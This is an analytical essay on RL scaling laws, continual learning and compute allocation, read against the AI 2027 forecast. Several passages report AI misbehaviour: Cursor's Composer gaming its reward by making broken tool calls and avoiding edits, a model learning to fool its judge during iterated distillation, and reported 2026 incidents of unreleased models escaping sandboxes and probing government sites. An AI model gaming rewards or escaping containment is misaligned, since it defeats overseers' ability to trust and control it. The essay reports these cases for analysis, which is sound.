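Most of the design choices that Khatri and colleagues tested changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling but had little effect on the ceiling itself. A few raised it. Calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe, but made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model once the rest of ScaleRL was in place. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but the model needed more than four times as many GPU-hours to make half of its gain. The larger Scout model had a ceiling of 0.710 and overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute.

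Early results can be misleading. Training with small batches of problems looked better at first than training with large ones, but its performance levelled off at a lower point. Some recipes also broke down before their performance came close to levelling off. A version of DeepSeek's method became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many of the model's answers reached the length limit.

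Each ceiling applies to one combination of model, recipe and set of problems. A company that ran RL almost continuously on the same tasks would soon be spending a lot for very little improvement. The continuous training in *AI 2027* is therefore worthwhile only if the company has the "ever-expanding suite" of tasks that the scenario describes. Khatri and colleagues did not add new problems during a run, so their results don't show how much a growing suite would raise the ceiling.

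### Why the curve differs from pretraining

The Chinchilla law for pretraining is a power law, in which each doubling of the training text removes a fixed share of the loss that more text can remove. Close to its ceiling, the sigmoid has almost the same form:

R ≈ A − K/Cᴮ

where K is a constant. The practical difference is in the exponent. Exponents in pretraining laws are typically around 0.3, so a doubling leaves about 81% of the gap. At that rate it takes ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, to reduce the gap to an eighth. With the exponent of 1.70 from the ScaleRL run, two doublings reduce it to less than a tenth. Pretraining can therefore go on yielding small gains over a huge range of compute, while RL on a fixed set of problems uses up its gains within a few doublings. The comparison is rough, because loss and pass rate measure different things and because developers usually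 enlarge the model and the data together in pretraining.

Khatri and colleagues also tried a power law on their largest run. Fitted to the same stretch of training as the sigmoid, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem every time. When they left out more of the early training, the predicted ceiling fell to 0.74. The sigmoid predicted 0.645 both times, and the real curve levelled off at about 0.65.

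### Larger models and repeated problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied how the size of the model affects learning. They used RL on more than 50,000 mathematics problems to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Their formula describes the failure rate L, the share of test problems that the model gets wrong:

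log L = −k × log C + E

E is a constant for each model, and k measures how efficiently the model learns. If k were 0.1, ten times the compute would multiply the failure rate by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. A model that failed half the problems would then fail 40% of them, and another tenfold increase would lower that to 32%.

Larger models learn more efficiently, but with a limit:

k = K / (1 + N₀/N)

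N is the number of weights, K is the highest possible efficiency, and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of K. A model nine times that size reaches 90% of K. The team fitted the law to models of up to 32 billion weights and predicted quite accurately how the 72-billion-weight model would learn. Efficiency improved little beyond 32 billion weights. With the same total compute, the 32-billion-weight model was ahead of the larger one at first, because each of its steps took less compute and it could take more of them. The formulas also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models.

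This law has no ceiling, so it predicts that the failure rate would approach zero with enough compute. The power law was wrong in the same way on the largest ScaleRL run. Tan and colleagues probably found no ceiling because they mostly measured models that were still improving quickly. A sigmoid and a power law can fit the middle of a run equally well but give very different predictions for the end, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

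Tan and colleagues also tested how often a model can reuse the same problems by reducing the number of different problems while keeping the total amount of practice constant. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but at 100 times the model overfitted, meaning it did worse on problems it hadn't seen. Pretraining text keeps nearly all its value for about four passes and then gradually loses it, so repetition seems to do less harm in RL, perhaps because the model writes a new solution each time. If this holds outside mathematics, 10,000 tasks used 25 times each could train a model about as well as 250,000 used once, and the supply of tasks would limit training less than their number suggests.

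### Dividing compute between attempts and updates

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how to spend it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, divide the number of attempts that a model makes during training into three factors:

total attempts = problems per batch × attempts per problem × updates of the weights

More attempts at each problem give a more reliable training signal but allow fewer updates within the same compute budget. In about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments with models of 4 billion to 8 billion weights, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. On problems that the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, it levelled off at 512, and 2,048 attempts brought no further improvement.

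The best number of attempts per problem levelled off at a lower value on hard problems, which the model initially solved at most once in 16 attempts, even though rare successes take more attempts to find. Many of these problems never produced a success, so extra attempts at them were wasted, and frequent updates on the solvable ones helped more. With only 500 problems instead of 6,000, the best number stopped rising at 256, and the model overfitted at 512. Here again, a fixed set of problems limits what additional compute can do.

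### Tests at 10 and 100 times the compute

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) extrapolated much further, but with small game-playing agents instead of language models. The Google DeepMind team trained agents on two games, Starpilot and Craftax, and rated them with Elo, the rating system used in chess. To get the ratings, it compared pairs of agents by which scored higher on the same versions of a game.

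The ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase added about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, which means that the new agent would do better than the old one about 80% of the time. The team fitted the lines to training runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and then checked them on larger ones:

| Compute | Error in Starpilot | Error in Craftax |
|---|---|---|
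| 10 times the largest fitted run | 41 points too high | 45 points too low |
| 100 times | 80 points too high | 81 points too high |

An error of 80 points changes the expected share of wins by about 11 percentage points. Both predictions at 100 times were too high. The gains may have been starting to shrink, or the settings may not have been ideal, since the team tried only one configuration per game at that scale. The Craftax agent still reached 54.0% on the game's benchmark, compared with a previous best of 20.6%, though it played through 135 billion frames and the earlier agent only 4 billion.

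Predictions of the ordinary game score were much worse, so the success depends on the measure. Elo only compares agents with each other, so a forecaster could predict that the next agent will usually beat the current one without knowing whether it will be able to do a particular job.

In Craftax, a larger agent beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴, and beat it again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the agents first learned to fight enemies, then found that entering a dungeon earned more reward and stopped fighting. Replacing one skill with another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller agent, which had played more of the game with the same compute, had the advantage. They doubt that one scaling law can cover every RL environment.

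All four teams found that they could predict the progress of a stable RL run some way ahead from its early part or from smaller runs. But the language-model experiments were small by current standards. The largest ScaleRL run used about as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model from January 2025, although on newer chips. The problems also had answers that a program could check, and no attempt was longer than about 32,000 tokens. None of the curves covers tasks that take a person a week, or training on thousands of kinds of task at once.

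### How much a model can learn from one reward

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord objects in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that RL is a very slow way to learn. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equal odds. During most of pretraining, a model gets about 3 bits it could not have predicted from each token of text, while in RL with a pass-or-fail grader it gets at most 1 bit from a whole attempt.

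| Training | Tokens per attempt | Most bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | | About 3 |
| RL on reasoning problems | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| RL on long agent tasks | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

The model gets the full bit only if it succeeds half the time. With success rate p, an attempt yields on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits, which is 0.47 at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 at 1%. Ord expects the problem to get worse as tasks get longer, because the model writes more tokens for each reward.

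Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more valuable than others. The exact wording of a hasty website comment has little value, while success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant to that task. Graders that give partial credit can also provide more than 1 bit.

RL improved R1 substantially while giving it little information. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* cites an estimate that R1's RL stage generated about 2 trillion tokens. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 200 million attempts and at most 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. A pretraining run of 15 trillion tokens provides more than 200,000 times as much. Yet RL was central to making R1 about as good on benchmarks as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. R1 already had the knowledge from pretraining, and a small amount of information about which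 attempts worked was enough to make it use that knowledge much better. The small amount of information per attempt is a reason to expect the compute needed per reward to rise steeply as tasks lengthen, but it doesn't show that RL fails to improve models.

Ord also compares RL with inference compute, which is what a model uses when it answers a question. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that RL compute has to rise 10,000-fold to match the gain from letting the model think with 100 times more compute. A forum version, *How well does RL scale?*, extends the comparison to pretraining:

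1. The jumps from GPT-1 to GPT-4 each took about 100 times more pretraining compute.
2. According to two earlier estimates, matching such a jump takes about 1,000 times more inference compute.
3. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference does, so it would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

He concludes that the recent gains were possible only because RL started from a very low base, and that most further gains will come from longer and more expensive answers. The ScaleRL results support part of this, since longer answers raised the performance ceiling in those experiments.

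Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on RL scaling is thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. Ord's ratios also describe what happens when a company scales up its existing methods, and methods change. Epoch's earlier article *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that o1 far outperformed its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, without much more training compute. Another new method of that kind could make RL much more efficient than the old curves imply, but scaling laws can't predict when it will arrive.

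### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers also disagree about what RL teaches. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with enough attempts the original models solved more. This suggests that RL mainly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find.

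An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose there are 100 problems. Before RL, the model solves each of 80 problems in 5% of attempts and never solves the other 20. After RL, it solves each of 60 problems in 90% of attempts and never solves the other 40.

| | Problems solved in 1 attempt, on average | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 4 | 80 |
| After RL | 54 | 60 |

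The trained model is far more useful, but it has lost 20 problems that the original could sometimes solve.

Some evidence does support longer training. Khatri and colleagues describe a study called ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies that the original model lacked. ProRL needed several measures to keep such a long run stable, so shorter or less careful runs may stop before new strategies appear.

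In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, more attempts per problem during training mainly improved a model's reliability on easy problems and mainly widened its range on hard ones. They measured reliability by how many problems the model solved in all of four attempts, and range by how many it solved at least once in four. The range also widened on problems that the original model had failed in all 128 attempts, although reliability and the average score fell.

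A model that fails a problem 128 times may still be able to solve it, since a model with a 1% success rate has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts. This makes it hard for either side to tell a new ability from a very rare one. The distinction may matter little to a customer, because if RL raises a success rate from one in 10,000 to one in two, the model can do something it could not do in practice before.

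The difference matters more for the repeated cycles of amplification and distillation in *AI 2027*. If RL can only make a model more reliable at problems it already solves occasionally, each cycle is limited to solutions the model can already find, and the company will need better pretraining or human examples to go further. If RL also lets the model sometimes solve new problems, the next cycle can train on those solutions. AlphaGo shows that RL can take a model far beyond its starting point, but Go provides unlimited games and a perfect way to grade them.

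### Transfer to other work

A model that keeps improving at the tasks it is trained on may not improve at others. Tan and colleagues trained models with RL on mathematics, and the models improved on every mathematics benchmark, from school exercises to competition problems. They improved only marginally at programming and graduate-level science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. All of these tests have checkable answers, so vague grading can't explain the poor transfer.

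Khatri and colleagues found that in mathematics too, when they trained with small batches, the pass rate on held-out problems from the training collection kept rising while results on separate benchmarks stagnated. Larger batches avoided this. A rising pass rate on problems from the training collection is therefore weak evidence that a model is becoming more useful, unless the developer also tests it on problems from other sources.

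Training can also damage skills a model already has. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had never solved, it could no longer solve many easier ones. Mixing in easier problems prevented most of the loss.

Ord thinks the main drawback of RL's low information is that it improves models narrowly. Pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised their developers. RL improves the skills that a company selects. One of DeepMind's agents was superhuman at Go but could not play noughts and crosses. Ord hypothesises that RL will produce fewer useful surprises, and that progress on a benchmark will be a weaker sign of progress elsewhere.

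Companies could address poor transfer by training on more kinds of task. In one ScaleRL run, the model trained on mathematics and code together and improved predictably at both, though its ceiling in mathematics was slightly lower than with mathematics alone. Barnett and colleagues expect training on thousands of varied environments to produce general ability. The experiment by Tan and colleagues shows that a company can't count on transfer from a few subjects, but it doesn't refute this forecast, because Barnett and colleagues would also expect such narrow training to transfer badly.

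The biggest gap in the evidence is work without an answer key. None of these scaling studies trained a model on management, research judgement or good writing. A company might still improve its models at such work with RL, but it can't use the ScaleRL curve to predict by how much.

### The forecast that RL would slow down

Epoch AI forecast in May 2025, in the same article that gives the figures for R1, that the rapid growth of RL compute would soon end. OpenAI had trained o3 with about ten times as much compute as o1, released four months earlier, and Epoch interpreted this figure as referring to RL compute. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which grows about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow too.

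Epoch expected RL compute to catch up with the largest training runs by 2026, a date that follows from a short calculation. If o1 used as much RL compute as R1, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the largest runs used somewhat more than 10²⁶, the gap was a factor of at least 170. Growing tenfold every three to five months, RL compute would close that gap in roughly seven to eleven months, or a little longer because the largest runs were growing as well.

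The fast growth continued for a while. Khatri and colleagues report that xAI's leap from Grok 3 to Grok 4 in 2025 was similar to the one from o1 to o3. Growth in RL compute has almost certainly slowed since then, as Epoch predicted. A tenfold increase every four months from o3's 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in April 2025 would give 6 × 10²⁹ by December 2026, about 600 times the 10²⁷ FLOP assumed earlier for the largest pretraining run of the year. Companies don't publish the figures that would show when the slowdown began.

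We can't infer the date from test scores either, because a model can score well with little RL of its own. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had impressive scores with less than 10²⁰ FLOP of RL because it had first learned to imitate solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini.

Epoch was less sure that progress in reasoning would slow down. It noted that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the gains so far, in which case models could keep improving quickly after growth in compute slowed. DeepSeek credits the post-training gains of its V4.1-Flash model to better data and environments, which fits this possibility. But preparing data and testing new methods also take compute, and Epoch warned that this research might use far more compute than the final training run.

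## Models that keep training after release

A company that runs RL on a fixed set of tasks soon gets little improvement for the money it spends, so it normally stops eventually, freezes the weights and releases the model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's Agent-2 is instead "built to never really finish training". Every day, OpenBrain replaces the weights with a version trained on data from the previous day's version.

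Much of this is true of any RL run. As SemiAnalysis explains, the model makes its next attempts with the weights from the latest training step, so it can learn many times a day from the attempts of a very recent version. The forecast differs only in that OpenBrain plans no end to the training and immediately uses the new weights as research assistants. A company that trained a model continuously for six months but gave its staff a new version only every two months wouldn't fit the forecast.

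### Four meanings of continual learning

People use "continual learning" and "online learning" for at least four different things:

| Meaning | What changes | How often |
|---|---|---|
| New versions from one base model | The weights, through more post-training | Every few months |
| Scheduled retraining on user interactions | The weights, for all users at once | Every few hours or days |
| Updates during use | The weights, while the model is working | Continuously |
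| Memory kept in text | Notes that the model reads, but not the weights | Immediately |

The code-editor company Cursor has released new versions from one base. It built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, and improved the second with more training and more complex RL environments. The late-2025 part of the scenario, in which OpenBrain "frequently" updates Agent-1, also fits this meaning. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog complained that the scenario had not defined "frequently", and that he had imagined daily or weekly training on new text from the internet. A co-author replied that continual learning comes in early 2027 in the story, so the earlier passage was not predicting it for 2025.

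Updates during use are still at the research stage. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them directly, without training. In the best session, its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. But it withdrew its edits in five of the eight sessions reported for that version of the experiment, and three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. Each session also started from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show that the gains can accumulate.

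Memory in text is much easier to manage. A company can keep each user's notes separate and delete them without touching the model. But the model has to reread the notes each time, and text holds little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. *AI 2027* forecasts that Agent-3 will store its long-term memory as vectors, the lists of numbers that a model uses internally, and that everyone in a company or an occupation might share a memory bank. This would still be memory rather than training, because the weights could stay the same.

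OpenBrain's daily updates only partly fit the table. A company might use a similar schedule to retrain a model on user interactions, but OpenBrain hasn't released Agent-2 to the public, so most of the data has to come from practice tasks and internal work.

### Retraining every few hours

Cursor was already retraining models faster than OpenBrain before 2027. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company uses reactions to these suggestions, from more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

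0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best if it makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

The method requires suggestions from the same weights that are about to be updated, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions before it can train again. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours, while most other developers released a new model every few months. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed for the same amount of use (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), so the model had mostly learned to leave out suggestions that users would have rejected.

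In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar process for Composer, which carries out larger programming tasks. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours:

1. It collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. It adjusts all the weights.
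4. It tests the new version to make sure that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

In a comparison run with users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer's developer measured these modest gains itself.

Composer matches the scenario's description quite closely. Cursor can update it more than once a day, and each version learns from what the previous one did, with users providing the feedback that a grader otherwise would. So the schedule was technically possible ten months before the date in the forecast. However, Composer is a specialised product built on another company's open model. The leading companies sell named versions released weeks or months apart. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, for example, were about ten weeks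 apart. Outsiders can't tell from these releases how often the companies update the versions they use internally.

Frequent updates are also harder to combine with long tasks. Composer's users usually respond within an hour. If the model worked on a task for three days, a five-hour cycle could produce 14 newer versions before anyone saw the result. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from an older version is more difficult. OpenBrain wants both long tasks and daily updates. These conflict less if the model works much faster than people, since it may finish a person's week-long task in a few hours.

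### How each round can improve on the last

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain learns from its models' own work mainly through iterated distillation and amplification, which repeatedly uses extra computing to get better answers and then trains the model to give them directly. Agent-3 often notices a mistake or has a new idea while thinking for a long time. OpenBrain trains it to reach the same conclusion in a single step, so the next long attempt starts with a more capable model.

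Whether this works depends heavily on the judge that selects the answers. Suppose the judge passes a share c of the good answers and a share f of the bad ones, and the new model learns to produce good and bad answers in the same proportions as those that passed. Then

new odds of a good answer = old odds × c/f

where the odds are the chance of a good answer divided by the chance of a bad one. Each round is an improvement as long as the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones. Here are two invented cases, in both of which the judge passes every good answer. In the first, it always passes 20% of the bad ones. In the second, the model gradually learns to write bad answers that the judge likes, and the share of bad answers that pass rises from 20% to 40%, then 80%, then 100%.

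| After round | Good answers, constant judge | Good answers, judge that the model learns to fool |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 57% | 40% |
| 3 | 87% | 45% |
| 4 | 97% | 45% |

A fairly weak judge is therefore good enough as long as it stays as reliable as it was at the start. If the model can learn to fool it, the judge soon stops being useful, and if it started rating bad answers above good ones, further rounds of training would make the model worse.

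Even with a good judge, several other things have to go right:

- The extra computing has to produce some answers that are better than the model's usual ones.
- The model has to be able to learn the improvement. It can learn a better way to plan an experiment, but no amount of training on past experiments will tell it the result of one that nobody has run.
- The training must not damage skills that later rounds need.
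- The company needs new problems that the model doesn't already solve reliably.

### Forgetting, drift and outdated tests

Researchers call it forgetting when a model gets worse at an old task because it has learned a new one. Feuerriegel (2026) studied the problem in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, using five years of data from Bosch, where models that predict maintenance needs had to cover 25 product configurations as the company introduced them. Methods designed for continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning. The result may not carry over to language models. Manufacturers often can't keep all their old sensor data, whereas an AI developer can mix old training text into the new, as Nvidia did in its mid-training recipe. Training on old text again uses computing power that could have gone into learning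 something new.

Language models forget too, as Cheng and colleagues found when they trained one only on problems it had never solved. Daily updates could make such losses hard to notice. If each update removed 0.1% of a skill that nobody was training, only 0.999³⁶⁵, or 69%, would remain after a year. A test with 1,000 questions has a random error of more than one percentage point for most scores, so it would not reveal the loss from one day to the next. To detect it, the developer would have to compare the latest version with one from months earlier as well as with yesterday's.

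Frequent retraining can also make a model's behaviour drift in ways nobody intended. Jackson and colleagues give two examples from Composer. Cursor at first discarded attempts with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid a negative reward by making a broken call when it was likely to fail the task. Later, Composer started to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. It edited less and less often until Cursor changed the reward.

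They argue that cheating is a bigger risk in this kind of training than in simulated environments, but also easier to detect, because real users notice when a model doesn't do its job. This is convincing for faults that users can see, but a user who accepts code with a hidden security hole would teach the model that the code was good.

Frequent updates also make safety testing harder. A five-hour cycle leaves time for automatic checks, but not for experts to spend weeks looking for dangerous abilities. If a company updated its model every day, the version tested in a three-week evaluation would be 21 updates old by the end. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Such a law would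 need to specify whether a daily update counts as a new training run.

### Patel's dilemma

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questions whether companies that pay for RL environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel can be close to AGI. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. He takes the companies' heavy spending on environments as a sign that they expect their models to remain poor at learning on the job.

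Patel's example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel answers that the biologist's job includes many small tasks like this one, which differ between laboratories and even from day to day, and that building a training process for each would not be worthwhile. A human worker can learn them from a few explanations and some experience.

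Patel considers two replies. The first is that companies need this clumsy training only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then discover a better way to learn. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn will solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades, and adds that an AI researcher wouldn't need training in PowerPoint. The second is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools, but not for knowledge specific to one company.

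A commenter defending *AI 2027* under the essay argues that AI doesn't need to learn like a person to speed up research. If AI could automate coding and help analyse experiments, it might shorten the remaining work on continual learning from 5 to 15 years to 1 to 3. Practice in enough different environments might also produce agents that can handle an unfamiliar job by taking notes, without any change to their weights.

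The commenter argues that a group of agents could learn a skill faster than any person, even if a model needs 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn it. A company can run tens of thousands of copies of the model and pool what they learn. The copies could identify a skill they lacked, build the environments to teach it, and update their shared weights. The commenter admits that this wouldn't work for a skill like winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

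Cursor's products support part of this reply. Tab improves by combining reactions from a huge number of users, though it may learn very little from each one. But users accept or reject edits millions of times a day, and each choice is a simple signal. The biologist's laboratory can't provide anything similar, so Patel's objection still applies to much of the work he has in mind.

His inference from the companies' spending is weaker. An environment that pays for itself within a year can be worth buying even if models learn on the job two years later. The spending suggests that companies don't expect human-like learning very soon, but it doesn't show that it is far away. Patel expects progress to be gradual. He predicted that in 2026 companies would probably release something they called continual learning, and that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. The commenter also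 now expects it to take longer than in the scenario.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies may also pause training for safety reasons. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI said it had stopped RL aimed at deployment for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, which suggests its other RL continued.

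OpenAI paused training again in September, for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI's incident report, cited in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), links the pause to an escape on 20 September through a gap in the company's internet filtering, which was separate from the incident in KQED's headline. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed RL on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

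The September pause also covered internal use of the frontier models, so OpenAI stopped generating data with them and training them on that data. Together, the two pauses lasted about 25 days, or 7% of a year. A company that trained its model on every remaining day could still claim to train "almost continuously", but not to update the model every day.

On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. The delay applies to pretraining, and UA.News adds that smaller internal research continues. The delay was still in force in December and is due to last until January, or longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. The announcement doesn't rule out continued RL on the company's existing models.

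A second measure could matter more for the forecast. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help create later ones, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). If this applied to every update, a model could go through at most 26 rounds of self-improvement a year, compared with 365 in the scenario. The 60 to 90 days Amodei had recommended would lower the limit to between four and six. If the rule covers only major new models, daily updates between them could continue.

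*AI 2027* includes no interruptions like these in early 2027. In January, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape and survive on its own. The company decides not to release the model but keeps training it, and in March the model is still "getting smarter every day". The scenario's more hopeful ending includes a slowdown, but only later in 2027, after AI has taken over much of the research. In reality, OpenAI paused training twice before January 2027 and resumed within weeks both times.

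## How computing power is divided between pretraining, post-training and data generation

A company that trains its current model all year has fewer chips left for pretraining the next one. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain accepts this and does hardly any pretraining by early 2027. The figures come from the scenario's supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean describes his projections of chip production and of each company's share as uncertain but informed, whereas he calls his breakdown of how a leading company uses its chips "a best guess not an informed forecast". The breakdown starts from estimates for OpenAI in 2024 and continues with guesses about the company's later priorities.

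### The usage table

Dean first gives the share of all computing power that goes to training runs, then divides it between pretraining and post-training. In 2026, for example, training runs get 40% of the total and pretraining gets 40% of that, or 16% of all computing power. The same conversion for the other periods gives these shares:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
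| Pretraining | 24% | 20% | 16% | 3% | 1% |
| Post-training | 16% | 20% | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| AI agents doing research | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Average total (H100-equivalents) | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

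Between 2026 and early 2027, pretraining's share of computing power falls by 13 percentage points and the share used to serve customers falls by 8. Research experiments gain 8 points, synthetic data gains 7, and post-training gains only 3. In absolute terms, pretraining falls from 640,000 H100-equivalents to 210,000, while post-training nearly doubles from about 1 million to 1.9 million because the company has more chips.

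A company can reuse RL attempts as synthetic data, so the combined figure of 54% for early 2027 is more meaningful than the two separate figures of 27%.

The overlap also affects how well the table fits the story. In March 2027, OpenBrain uses three of its data centres to generate training data and two to update the weights, a ratio of 60 to 40. The table gives 27% to synthetic data and 30% to training, or 47 to 53. The ratios would match if a little over a quarter of the computing power in post-training was used to generate attempts, which is plausible because generating attempts is a large part of RL.

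### The chain behind Agent-2

The supplement has Agent-2 training from April 2026 to March 2027 on 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The calculation goes like this:

1. The world has an average of 38 million H100-equivalents during this period.
2. The leading company uses 14% of them, or 5.3 million.
3. It spends 36% of its computing power on training runs, which is the equivalent of 1.9 million H100s.
4. One H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. At full speed, the chips would do 6 × 10²⁸ operations.
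5. Chips never run at full speed, because they wait for data and for each other. The share of the maximum that they achieve is called utilisation. At 40%, the total is 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and at 30% it is 1.8 × 10²⁸.

Dean uses several figures for utilisation, including 35% for pretraining and 20% for post-training. With the 2026 division of training, those two average 26%, which gives 1.6 × 10²⁸. The results from all of Dean's figures round to 2 × 10²⁸, so the choice makes little difference here.

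The company's share of the world's chips looks reasonable. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI at 10% to 15% of the operational total at the end of 2025. The 36% for training is less certain, since that part of the supplement is only a best guess. The calculation also gives all of this computing power to one model. Companies train several, and if half of it went to smaller models and failed runs, Agent-2 would get only 10²⁸ FLOP.

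The total also covers post-training. If pretraining made up 40% of the total, as in the table for 2026, Agent-2's pretraining would take 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the figure assumed earlier for the largest pretraining run of 2026.

A year is a long time for a training run. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are inefficient, because a company that started later could use better methods and chips. It estimates that methods improve 3-fold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys improves 1.35-fold, or 4.05-fold together. Suppose a run has to end on a certain date and uses the methods and chips available when it began. A run of T years then achieves an amount of useful work proportional to

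T × 4.05⁻ᵀ

which is greatest when T = 1/ln 4.05, or about 0.71 years. This is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch's central estimate. But the penalty for exceeding it is small at first, and a 12-month run achieves only about 6% less than the best possible one. The argument is also weaker for Agent-2's post-training, because a company that works in repeated rounds can adopt new methods between them.

### Synthetic data in 2024

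The supplement's estimate of compute for synthetic data in 2024 is inconsistent. Dean puts OpenAI's total compute budget for the year at 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and assigns 20% of it to synthetic data, which would be 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But his text gives half that amount, 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and describes it as the output of 50,000 H100s working all year.

Those chips would produce about 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the 30% utilisation used for the total budget, or 2.5 × 10²⁶ at about 16%. Generating text usually makes poorer use of chips than training does, so the lower utilisation could be right. In that case, synthetic data took 20% of the company's chips but only about 10% of the operations in the stated budget. Otherwise, one of the two figures is wrong by a factor of two.

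The supplement's illustration of what this could buy follows the lower figure. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight. The illustration has two parts:

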